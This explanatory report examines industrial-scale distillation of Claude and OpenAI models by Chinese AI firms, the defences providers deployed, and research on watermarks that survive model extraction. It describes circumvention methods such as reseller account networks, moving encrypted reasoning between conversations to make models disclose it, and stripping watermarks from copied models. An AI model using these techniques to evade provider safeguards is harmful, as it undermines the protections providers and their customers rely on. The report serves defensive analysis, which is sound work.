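Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it through resellers, whose services are known as "transfer stations". The resellers create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen or virtual payment cards, or use API keys stolen from real customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, Just Security reports. In an April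 2026 memo, the White House accused China of the same tactic, using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International.

Resellers make linked accounts harder to use as evidence. A shared payment card may show that 500 accounts belong to one reseller, but the reseller's customers can include several AI companies and many people who only want a chatbot. The chatbot users' ordinary requests dilute the evidence against the group, even if the links are correct. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved to a second pool, and some accounts in that pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious activity to a particular organisation before acting, instead of banning resellers' accounts one at a time.

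Identity checks do not require judging the queries. Anthropic can require users to verify who they are when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. In February it also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had used most. The NSA, CISA and FBI found that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. The agencies therefore recommend comparing each account's usage with its subscription.

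Ban counts give some idea of the scale. OpenAI acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week in 2026, and the pace rose sharply over the summer, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. These numbers measure effort better than success, because an extractor who replaces every banned account on the same day raises the total while losing little.

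A provider sees only its own part of a campaign. The agencies report that Chinese companies spread their requests over several providers, cloud platforms and resellers, using software that switches routes when one is blocked. Zhipu aimed one campaign at another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade that model's answers, so Anthropic could see the grading but only the other company could see the extraction. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on the same day as Anthropic's February figures, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. OpenAI later shared its findings about the July campaign with the Forum, and both OpenAI and Anthropic exchange technical indicators with other providers.

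### How long the record lasts

A monitor can compare a query only with earlier queries that the provider has kept in some form. OpenAI traced the July campaign back to the first of the month, more than three weeks before the spike, so it must have kept some record for that long. In an investigation of biological research, Anthropic mentions searching 30 days of activity by institutions linked to adversarial states. If a provider deleted everything after 30 days and an extractor spread a campaign evenly over a year, the monitor could never examine more than about a twelfth of the campaign's queries at once.

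Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider agrees not to store their prompts and answers. A classifier can still examine each request as it arrives, but the provider cannot compare its text with that of earlier requests. Anthropic lists the abuse of zero retention among the ways state-linked users evade its controls, and regards data retention as necessary for identifying misuse in biology. If the contract allowed it, a monitor could keep a running summary instead of the text, much as HODA kept only 11 numbers per account.

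Honest customers have good reasons to want their text deleted. The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed to Claude included surveillance data about one individual, working passwords for a Russian government database and a technology company's internal plans. Anthropic's investigators read enough of this material to describe it in a public report, and the people who wrote the requests probably did not know that Anthropic had received them. A longer query history gives a monitor more evidence but also leaves more private text that someone could read or steal.

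### Protecting the reasoning

A provider can make its answers less useful for training without knowing who is asking. Anthropic and OpenAI do this by hiding their models' reasoning. A model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a conversation, so OpenAI gives the customer's software an encrypted copy, which the software sends back with the next request. Tom's Hardware explains that this way OpenAI does not have to store the reasoning. Anthropic instead sends a "thinking signature", a reference that its API uses to look up the reasoning.

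The July operators got round OpenAI's encryption by taking encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asking a model there to write it out. Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of a similar attack on Claude. Outside researchers confirmed the weakness in early July by getting weaker models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reveal reasoning that the same company's stronger models had produced. After the companies acknowledged the researchers' report, the attacks no longer worked.

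Both companies then restricted how their models' reasoning can be reused. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that, on Anthropic's newer models, API accounts created since 31 August cannot change certain earlier parts of a conversation, and that older models cannot read the newer ones' reasoning. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that OpenAI ties the reasoning of its GPT-6.2 models to the conversation that produced it and discards it if someone edits an earlier message. These rules apply however slowly the requests arrive and however many accounts send them.

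Anthropic combined these restrictions with two classifiers for detecting extraction attempts and faster bans for linked accounts, sometimes within two hours of a campaign's start. On 12 October it announced that distillers were extracting 90 to 99 per cent fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. This figure covers all the measures together, so it does not show how much monitoring contributed. It also rests on Anthropic's own measurements, and would overstate the fall if distillers extracted tokens by a method Anthropic did not recognise.

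Even a 99 per cent fall in exchanges could leave an extractor with plenty of material. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is about 1.5 million, while 1,000 reasoning traces were enough to train s1. The comparison is rough because exchanges vary in length and usefulness. A company that wants many skills would suffer more from losing most of its supply than one that wants a narrow skill, which could still have enough.

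Extractors can also turn to another provider. Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model, then gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A fall in extraction from one model may therefore overstate the fall across the industry.

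In November, OpenAI reported a test of its defences in which six AI models acted as attackers and adapted their methods to the responses they received. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded, according to Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

| Reasoning the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, new safeguards |
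|---|---:|---:|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The improvement is large, but the average success rate is a poor measure of the best attack. If every attack succeeded independently 0.2 per cent of the time, an extractor would need about 500 attempts for each trace, and a monitor could notice the failures. If one technique in 500 worked every time, the average would be the same, but the extractor would need to find that technique only once. The company that sent Claude 12,000 different requests was searching for such techniques. OpenAI's test also compares two different models, so the safeguards may not account for the whole change.

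### The price of blocking

Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, even when the customer receives no answer, to make repeated testing of its defences expensive. According to KultureGeek, the charge applies where Anthropic estimates that its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. The calibrated proof of work that Dziedzic and colleagues proposed also burdens extractors, by requiring more computation, but honest customers still receive an answer. Under Anthropic's policy, customers whose requests are wrongly blocked can be charged without receiving one.

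The defences inconvenience honest customers in other ways too. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that several developers had to change their software to suit the new rules on reasoning. According to The Tribune, Anthropic also caps the usage of persistent abusers and has turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic. Giving up that revenue is some evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, since it could get publicity more cheaply. Anthropic concedes that it does not know how long the defences will keep working.

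### Conversations bought from others

Resellers can save the conversations that pass through their services and sell them as training data. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from applications and routing services that people used to reach Claude. Monitoring the content of the queries could not have revealed the purchase, because the queries came from ordinary users.

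Anthropic may have learned of the purchase only because SenseTime was careless. SenseTime used Claude to write the software that prepared the transcripts for training, and to launch and supervise the training itself. Anthropic does not name this as its source, but its investigators would have seen from this work what SenseTime was doing. A buyer that used another model, or none, would have left Anthropic no such evidence.

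According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese ones, including MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax built it to collect conversations. The inference is reasonable, though a reseller could also leave out Chinese models because its customers can get them elsewhere.

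Account checks still have some use, because a provider that shuts down a reseller cuts off the reseller's future supply of conversations, even if all its customers are honest. But the provider cannot recover conversations already sold, and it cannot ban a legitimate application merely for keeping logs. No one knows how common such purchases are, because providers learn about them mostly by accident or from informants.

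### The accusations and the replies

The US government has made stronger claims than the companies. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of the six firms' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The scale shows how much the firms wanted the data, but it is much weaker evidence of how good their models would have been without it.

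The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. According to the agencies, R1 came out in early 2025, so DeepSeek could not have used either model to train the original version. It might have used them to train later versions of V3, but in that case the agencies' dates for the campaign are wrong.

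Other entries in the advisory are also odd. The models that Moonshot supposedly extracted include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report acknowledges only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu. The agencies may have had information that Anthropic lacked or left out. These problems make the advisory a poor guide to which company copied which model, but they do not refute its main accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI support with their own observations.

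China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on 9 September, saying they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a widely used and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The second argument is true of distillation in general, but is not a response to the charge that the companies used false identities and stolen cards. In July, Moonshot denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Z.ai did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October announcement.

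Outsiders can do little to check who was behind the accounts. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for linking part of the July campaign to Moonshot. Anthropic describes the kinds of metadata it used but has not published the records. Both companies have reasons to withhold details that would help extractors avoid detection and might expose customers. Their reports support each other to some extent, because they separately named Moonshot and described similar attacks on hidden reasoning. But the companies also share information, so their attributions may not be fully independent.

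### How much the copying contributed

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a student learned. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude in the February report are fewer than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to distil R1 into smaller models, but they could still have contributed a lot, since s1 improved a great deal with only 1,000 traces. The larger totals include exchanges that were not examples for a student to imitate. Zhipu used most of its 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to clean material it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with its software and research, which may have improved its models without any distillation.

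Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in the targeted skills with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The campaigns could therefore have contributed a lot to the Chinese companies' models, but the experiments do not show that they did, because the companies also had capable models and other training data of their own. Anthropic also has a policy interest in how large the contribution was, because it supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argued in February that people wrongly take the Chinese companies' progress as proof that the restrictions do not work.

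OpenAI tested how much an extractor gains from seeing a teacher model's hidden reasoning. It trained two copies of the same student model on the teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw only what a customer would see, including a summary of the reasoning. The student with the exact reasoning usually did better after this first round of training. OpenAI then trained both further with reinforcement learning. After that, the student with the exact reasoning stayed ahead only when the students could use the largest amount of computing tested, Okdiario reports. With less computing, the other student did better.

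OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the spread of dangerous skills. The result is more mixed for an extractor that can continue training, as all the companies that Anthropic and OpenAI accuse appear able to do. Such a company might lose little by collecting only visible answers and summaries, which are also the easiest to obtain with queries that resemble ordinary users' queries.

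## Marks in a classifier's answers

A monitor has little to detect when an attacker collects visible answers through ordinary-looking queries. A watermark could still work if it passes from the teacher to the student through those answers. Researchers first worked on this problem with image classifiers, and their earliest watermarks did not pass to the student.

### Marks that copying leaves behind

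In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Uchida, Nagai and colleagues hid a message in the weights of one layer. The layer consists of filters, small grids of numbers that the network slides across an image. The owner averages the filters into one list and multiplies it by a secret table of random numbers, which gives a total for each bit of the message. A positive total means 1 and a negative one means 0. If the averaged filter is (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and a row of the table is (1, 2, −1), the total is 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.4, so the bit is 0. If that bit should be 1, extra training adjusts the weights until the total is positive.

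This watermark can identify a stolen file of weights, but it does not survive extraction. The student starts from random weights, and training changes them only until its answers resemble the teacher's. Many sets of weights give the same answers, so matching the teacher does not require weights that encode the message.

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) puts the watermark in the model's behaviour instead. The owner trains the model to give randomly chosen labels to a private trigger set of abstract images. An unrelated model is unlikely to give the same labels, so the owner can test a suspect model through its API, without seeing its weights. But an extractor never sends the abstract images, so the student model trained on the API's answers never learns their labels.

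Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, use a toy network to show how extraction can remove a watermark. The network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers yes if their sum is more than 1. As a watermark, its owner also makes it answer yes whenever the second number is −1, which no ordinary input contains. An extractor who sends only ordinary inputs gets a copy that adds 0.96 times the first number to 1.08 times the second and answers yes if the total is more than 1. This is almost the original rule. But the copy's neurons treat negative inputs as zero, so when the second number is −1, the total is at most 0.96 and the copy answers no, which means the watermark is lost.

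Real networks behaved similarly. A teacher trained on handwritten digits gave the chosen label to almost all of its trigger images, but its student did so only 0.3 percentage points more often than an unmarked model.

### A few wrong answers

DAWN (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) solves this problem by marking the answers to the extractor's own queries. It deliberately returns a wrong label for a small share of them. A student that trains on the answers memorises the wrong labels along with the right ones, and the provider can later check whether a suspect model repeats the wrong ones.

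DAWN handles each query in four steps:

1. It puts the image and a secret key through a cryptographic hash, a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same image and key. The output is 256 bits long.
2. It reads the first 128 bits as a number. If the number is below r × 2¹²⁸, where r is the marking rate, DAWN marks the answer. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, it marks about one image in 200.
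3. For a marked answer, it uses the other 128 bits to shuffle the teacher's highest probabilities among the classes, so that the wrong class comes out on top.
4. It adds the image and its wrong label to a list for that customer.

Because the hash depends only on the image and the key, anyone who sends the same image gets the same answer. If the wrong labels changed between requests, an extractor could find them by sending each image twice, then leave those images out of the training data.

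Near-identical images are harder to handle, because changing a single pixel changes the hash completely. Szyller and colleagues propose instead hashing a rough description of the image, which small changes rarely alter. They take the numbers that a middle layer of the teacher computes from the image, and replace each with 1 if it is above its usual value and 0 if it is below. In a test on digits, at least 85 per cent of slightly altered marked images kept both their description and the teacher's underlying prediction. With the largest alterations tested, this fell to 74 per cent. The main experiments did not include this protection, so they do not show how well the full system works.

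To test a suspect model, the provider gives a customer's list to a trusted judge, who submits the images and counts how many of the wrong labels come back. The judge also checks that the provider registered the list in a dated public record, as a precaution against false claims of ownership. If the list has T marks and an innocent model matches each with probability q, the p-value for k matches is

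Σ C(T, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ᵀ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to T

where C(T, i) is the number of ways to choose i marks from T. Szyller and colleagues assume that q is one divided by the number of classes, or 10 per cent for a ten-class teacher. This seems about right. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, tried lists of 100 marks on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models, and estimated that an innocent model would match more than 16.4 per cent of a list only 5 per cent of the time. With q at 10 per cent, the formula gives 16 matches in 100 a p-value of about 4 per cent.

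DAWN makes the teacher slightly less accurate for everyone, because it does not distinguish extractors from honest customers. A marking rate of 0.5 per cent lowers accuracy by up to half a percentage point. Szyller and colleagues used rates between 0.03 and 0.43 per cent for their six teachers and consider the loss negligible. It may still matter to a customer who needs the right label for a particular image, because asking again returns the same wrong one. They mention medical imaging as a field where extractors have few images and would find DAWN's watermark hard to remove, but a provider could hardly justify deliberately giving doctors wrong answers.

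Szyller and colleagues tested DAWN against Juuti and colleagues' extraction method and Knockoff Nets. The student models reproduced between 71 and 100 per cent of the marks, above the 50 per cent required to identify a copy. (For one road-sign student, the paper gives both 100 and 72.5 per cent.) The marks are wrong labels, but they had little effect on the accuracy of five of the six students.

An extractor can weaken the watermark with standard techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data. In one CIFAR-10 student, these techniques cut the share of marks reproduced from 92 to 25 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 79 to 77 per cent. The extractor needs correctly labelled images to choose the right settings, and may not have them. The experiment used 250 marks, far more than a small extraction contains, so 25 per cent still meant about 62 matches, compared with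 about 25 for a model that was not extracted.

### How many marks reach a small extraction

At a marking rate of 0.5 per cent, the answers to 1,000 queries contain five marks on average, and the answers to 10,000 contain 50. The table is for a ten-class teacher and a student that reproduces about half the marks. The last column shows how many of a million customers' lists an innocent model would match by chance at least as well as the student does, if all the lists were the same length.

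| Queries | Marks | Matches | p-value | Chance matches among a million lists |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 5 | 3 | 0.009 | 8,560 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.002 | 1,635 |
| 5,000 | 25 | 13 | 0.0000002 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 25 | 0.000000000001 | 0.000001 |

Three matches in five are decent evidence if the provider already suspects one customer, but worthless if it searches every customer's list for a match. Even five matches in five would turn up by chance about ten times in a million lists.

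The number of marks also varies by chance around the average, and about one extraction in eight with 1,000 queries would carry two or fewer. If the extractor discourages memorisation, so that the student reproduces only a quarter of the marks, the provider can expect about one match among five marks. A model trained independently would match at least one of the five 41 per cent of the time.

The provider can mark more answers, but the share of wrong answers rises quickly. Szyller and colleagues calculate that a ten-class teacher with a million customers needs 109 marks per extraction to keep the chance of any false match below 1 in 2⁶⁴, an extremely strict standard. To fit 109 marks into 1,000 queries, DAWN would have to answer about one query in nine wrongly.

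Szyller and colleagues set the marking rate by dividing the number of marks needed by the number of queries they expect a useful extraction to take. For their larger CIFAR-10 teacher they assumed 100,000 queries, which gives a rate of 0.109 per cent. Lukas and colleagues needed only about 5,000 images to bring a student within five percentage points of a different CIFAR-10 teacher, though their extractor had suitable images and started from a network already trained on another task. At 0.109 per cent, five or six of the answers to 5,000 queries would be marked.

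Some extractions use too few queries to be marked reliably at any reasonable rate. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy a logistic regression. At a marking rate of 0.5 per cent, an extraction of that size would receive no marked answers about four times in five. A logistic regression is also too simple to memorise isolated wrong answers, and Szyller and colleagues designed DAWN only for neural networks.

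Slow extraction doesn't change the marks, but the provider has to keep each marked image for as long as it may want to test a suspect model. Szyller and colleagues estimate that lists of these images for a million customers would take up a few terabytes at most, which is cheap to store. Customers' privacy is a bigger obstacle, since a provider that has agreed not to keep queries cannot keep these lists.

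### Marks divided among accounts

An extractor who uses many accounts gets the same wrong labels as one who uses a single account, so the student model learns the same marks. But the provider may no longer know which marks to test. Suppose 400 accounts send 25 queries each. The 10,000 answers contain about 50 marks, but most accounts receive none and few receive more than one, so no single account's list of marks can provide convincing evidence.

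Testing every customer's marks together does not solve this. If a million customers send 1,000 queries each, the provider has about 5 million marks. An innocent model would match about 500,000 of them, with a standard deviation of about 670, while the student's 50 marks could add at most 45 matches. But if the provider links the 400 accounts through payment data, it can test their 50 marks alone, and 25 matches would be overwhelming evidence. DAWN therefore depends on linking accounts, much as a monitor does.

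Szyller and colleagues suggest raising the marking rate in proportion to the number of colluding accounts. For a teacher with 256 classes, which needs only 27 marks per list, they could allow for 35 accounts and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. They assumed that real extractors would use a few tens of accounts at most and relied on identity checks to stop anyone opening more, but the campaigns of 2026 used thousands.

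The difficulty arises because DAWN's marks are isolated exceptions, which the provider can test only with the images the extractor sent. The provider could test for a more general pattern with new inputs, as it can with the text watermarks that Chang and colleagues studied.

### Tying the mark to the task

Jia and colleagues developed a watermark of this kind for classifiers. As with a trigger set, the owner trains the teacher to give a chosen label to marked images, for example to call a "1" with a small white square in it a "9". In ordinary training, the teacher learns to recognise the square with a few neurons that do little else, and the student does not reproduce these neurons. Jia and colleagues instead train the teacher to use the same internal features for marked images and real 9s. A student that learns to recognise 9s from the teacher's answers should then pick up the watermark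 too, even though the extractor never sends a marked image.

To do this, they use the soft nearest-neighbour loss, which measures how well two groups of points are separated:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln [ Σ exp(−d²ᵢⱼ/T) / Σ exp(−d²ᵢₖ/T) ]

Each of the N points is the list of numbers that a layer computes from one image, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between points i and j. The numerator sums over the other points in point i's group, and the denominator sums over all the other points. T controls how much distant points count. The fraction is therefore the share of a point's close neighbours that belong to its own group.

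Suppose T is 1 and each group has two points on a line. If one group is at 0 and 1 and the other at 10 and 11, each point's only close neighbour is in its own group, so the fractions are almost 1 and the loss is almost 0. If the groups are at 0 and 2 and at 1 and 3, each point's closest neighbours are in the other group, and the loss is about 3.4.

Minimising this loss would separate the groups, so Jia and colleagues train the network to increase it. They add up the loss over the network's layers, multiply the sum by a weight κ and subtract the result from the usual training loss, which rewards the network for mixing marked images with real ones. A larger κ makes the watermark more durable but can make the teacher less accurate. In their tests, accuracy fell by 0.81 percentage points on average and by about three at worst.

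The table shows how much more often each model gave marked images the chosen label than an unmarked model did, in percentage points.

| Task | Ordinary trigger set, teacher | Ordinary trigger set, student | Entangled, teacher | Entangled, student |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Digits (MNIST) | 100 | 0.3 | 100 | 66 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 99 | 9 | 88 | 58 |
| Spoken words | 99 | 4 | 96 | 42 |
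| Clothing, deeper network | 76 | 6 | 94 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 8 | 26 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 | 68 | 22 |

Entanglement helped on every task, but the students kept less of the watermark on the harder tasks and in the deeper network. The CIFAR-10 result also varied widely between runs, with an average of 19 and a standard deviation of 12 points, so some students may have kept almost none of the watermark.

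Jia and colleagues calculate that fewer than 100 queries to the suspect model are enough to claim ownership with 95 per cent confidence, and that about 30 are enough if the model gives the chosen label more than 23 per cent of the time. This is a weak standard for an accusation, because it allows a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Unlike with DAWN, the provider can make new marked images whenever it wants more evidence, but they all have the same trigger and the same two classes. If an independently trained model confuses the two, more queries will only add to the false evidence against it. Jia and colleagues choose the trigger carefully for this reason, since a bar near the top of a "1" could make any model classify it as a "7".

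With entanglement, the provider also does not need to know which accounts the extractor used, because it tests with its own images. It is less clear whether entanglement works for small extractions, because Jia and colleagues trained each student on the teacher's answers to its entire training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 50,000 images. The results do not show how much of the watermark a student would inherit from 1,000 answers.

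The watermark's safety also depends on secrecy. Jia and colleagues tested an extractor who knew the trigger and tried to undo the entanglement during copying, but had to guess which two classes the owner had linked. On clothing, the watermark fell from 49 to 23 per cent after a wrong guess, still enough to claim ownership, and to 6 per cent after a right one. With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs to try, and each guess requires training another student.

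### Eleven watermarks under attack

Researchers who propose a watermark usually choose which attacks to test it against. Lukas and colleagues instead tested 11 published watermarks, including all four described here, against a common set of removal attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The attacks included altering a stolen model's weights, altering the images it receives and copying it through its answers. For each pairing of watermark and attack, both the defender and the attacker could choose their best settings. An attack succeeded if it pushed the watermark below the detection threshold for a 5 per cent false-positive rate and lowered the model's accuracy by no more than five percentage points.

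Lukas and colleagues found that none of the 11 watermarks survived every attack. On CIFAR-10, attackers could remove each one while losing less than a percentage point of accuracy. No single attack removed all of them, but some combinations of attacks did, so an attacker could remove a watermark even if the provider kept its choice secret.

The two watermarks designed for extraction did better than most. On CIFAR-10, only one attack removed DAWN's watermark, a form of extraction that Lukas and colleagues designed against it. The attack exploits the difficulty of giving altered versions of an image the same answer. It needs several queries for each image, so a monitor such as SEAT, which looks for near-duplicates, has more to detect. Removing the entangled watermark from ImageNet models lowered their accuracy by about three percentage points, compared with at most two for the other watermarks.

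Szyller and colleagues had already found a weakness in their own method. If an extractor uses the first student to teach a second one with different images, most of the marks disappear, for the same reason that trigger sets do. The second student reproduced between 3 and 18 per cent of them. It was one to ten percentage points less accurate than the original teacher when the extractor had plenty of photographs, but 44 to 62 points less accurate, and therefore of little use, when the extractor had few. The extractor sends the provider no queries during the second round of copying, so a monitor cannot detect it.

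Lukas and colleagues gave their attackers considerable advantages. The attackers knew which watermark they faced and, in most tests, the teacher model's architecture. Attackers who copied the model could also use all of its training images. Copying the ImageNet teacher successfully took at least 500,000 images, a hundred times as many as for CIFAR-10, which is a lot of traffic for an extractor trying to go unnoticed.

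## Watermarked text and the student that inherits the mark

A language model's answer may be hundreds of words long, and at many points several words would work equally well. The provider can use a secret key to choose among them, which leaves a pattern in the text without making the answer wrong. An image classifier answers with a label, so its provider can mark it only by returning some wrong labels or by training it to respond to a trigger.

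### Green and red words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method. Before the model writes each token, the vocabulary is split into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, using a secret key and the preceding token or tokens, called the window. The split looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. The model then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token before choosing, which multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ.

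Suppose the model is equally likely to write "big" or "large" next, and the preceding word puts only "large" on the green list. If δ is ln 2, or about 0.7, the odds of "large" double and the model writes it two times in three. After a different word the lists change, and "big" may be the green one. A reader sees nothing odd, because the model still uses both words.

A stricter version of the scheme forbids red tokens altogether. *Necessary and Sufficient Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a model that has written "Barack" when "Obama" is on the red list, so it cannot finish the name. With the softer version, if the model gave "Obama" a probability of 99 per cent, doubling the odds of green tokens lowers it only to 98 per cent. The model will almost always finish the name, but the key has almost no influence on that choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out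 that their watermark is weak wherever the model puts most of its probability on one or a few tokens.

To test a text, the provider works out the lists again and counts the green tokens. It needs the key and the text, but not the model. If G of T scored tokens are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

which measures the surplus of green tokens in standard deviations. With half the vocabulary green, a text of 100 scored tokens should contain about 50 green ones by chance, with a standard deviation of 5. If it contains 65, z is 3 and the p-value is roughly 0.001. If every choice were as open as the one between "big" and "large", a typical text would reach that level of evidence after about 86 tokens.

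### Changing only the source of randomness

Green lists alter the model's probabilities, which a provider that sells answers may not want. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, avoids this. A language model normally uses a random number to choose among the plausible next words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that this kind of watermark keeps the probabilities and replaces the random number with one derived from the key and a few of the preceding words.

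SynthID-Text chooses each word through a tournament, which *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes as having several layers. In a single round, the model draws two candidates from its usual probabilities, and the key gives each word a value of 0 or 1 that depends on the context. The candidate with the higher value wins, and ties are broken at random. If the model is equally likely to draw "big" or "large", and the key gives "large" a 1 and "big" a 0, then "large" wins unless both draws are "big", so the model writes it three times in four. In other contexts the values are reversed or equal, so averaged over contexts the model still writes each word half the time.

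Only someone with the key can see the pattern. In this example, 62.5 per cent of the words the model writes have the value 1, compared with 50 per cent in unmarked text. The provider can count the 1s as it would count green words, so "green" will refer to both from here on.

### How a student picks up the pattern

A watermark is radioactive if it can be detected in a student trained on marked data. Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 for marked images that leave a trace in any classifier trained on them. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary text watermarks have this property too, although their inventors meant them only for recognising machine-written text.

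A student learns which words tend to follow which. If the teacher's key puts "large" on the green list after "a very", the training text contains "a very large" more often than it otherwise would, and the student becomes a little more likely to write it. But the lists for different windows are unrelated, so learning that "large" is green after "a very" doesn't help the student predict which words are green after "one of". The student therefore inherits a separate bias for each sequence of words in its training text, and has no bias after any other sequence.

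Running the provider's detector on text that the suspect model writes works badly, because the student never saw a marked choice for most of the windows in that text. Sander and colleagues instead try to recreate the contexts in which the teacher made its choices. How well this works depends on whether the provider has the suspect's weights or only API access, and on whether it kept the text it sent to the extractor. They consider it most realistic that the provider did not keep that text, because the extractor used unidentifiable accounts or hid among other customers.

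With the weights, the test takes four steps:

1. The provider collects marked text from its own model. It uses the extractor's transcripts if it has them, and otherwise generates new text on the subjects it thinks the extractor copied.
2. It feeds this text to the suspect and records, at each position, the token that the suspect considers most likely to come next.
3. It works out the green list from the preceding tokens of the teacher's text and checks whether the suspect's choice is on it.
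4. It discards repeats, counts the green choices and calculates a p-value.

Sander and colleagues call this reading mode, because the suspect model processes the teacher's text instead of generating its own. If the provider has only API access, it must send prompts and score the replies. It can still improve the test by scoring only tokens whose window occurs in the teacher's marked text.

### Repeats that would convict an innocent model

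The fourth step is essential because without it the suspect could score points merely by copying. If the marked text reads "The train was late. The train was late again.", the suspect will probably predict "late" after the second "The train was" because that word followed the same phrase in the first sentence. The teacher's key helped to choose "late", so the word is more likely than usual to be green. Sander and colleagues therefore score a window only if it has not already appeared in the text the suspect is reading, or in the prompt when they use an API.

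The audit also counts each combination of window and token only once. A combination's colour never changes, so counting it 1,000 times would be like tossing a coin once and recording the result 1,000 times.

They tested the rules on a student that had trained on no marked text. A valid test gives such a student p-values that average 0.5. With the rules, the averages were 0.46 using the student's weights and 0.42 using its replies. When they removed duplicate combinations but still scored windows that the suspect had just read, the averages fell to 0.053 using the weights and to less than 10⁻³⁰ using replies, which would wrongly look like overwhelming proof of copying.

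### The share of marked training text

In the main experiment, Llama-2-chat-7B was the teacher and the older Llama-1-7B was the student. The teacher wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. A quarter of the vocabulary was green, the window was two tokens, and δ was 3, which makes the watermark strong. If the model's probability were spread evenly over the vocabulary, this boost would raise the green share from 25 to 87 per cent. Sander and colleagues kept the total amount of training text the same and varied how much of it was watermarked.

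| What the provider has | Suspect's weights | Suspect's replies only |
|---|---|---|
| The extractor's transcripts | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked |
| No transcripts | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked, and below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10% | p around 10⁻⁵ with 10% marked |

One per cent of the training text is about 1,000 pairs, or 140,000 tokens, so a provider with the right transcripts could recognise a small extraction even after the extractor had mixed the answers with 99 times as much other text. Without transcripts, the provider needed about 5,000 pairs and the student's weights. Using replies alone, it needed about 10,000 pairs and, for the audit, about 10,000 queries to the suspect.

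The student's average score on four benchmarks was almost the same whether it was trained on unmarked text (15.8 per cent) or entirely on watermarked text (15.7 per cent). An extractor who looked only at these scores would have no reason to suspect a watermark.

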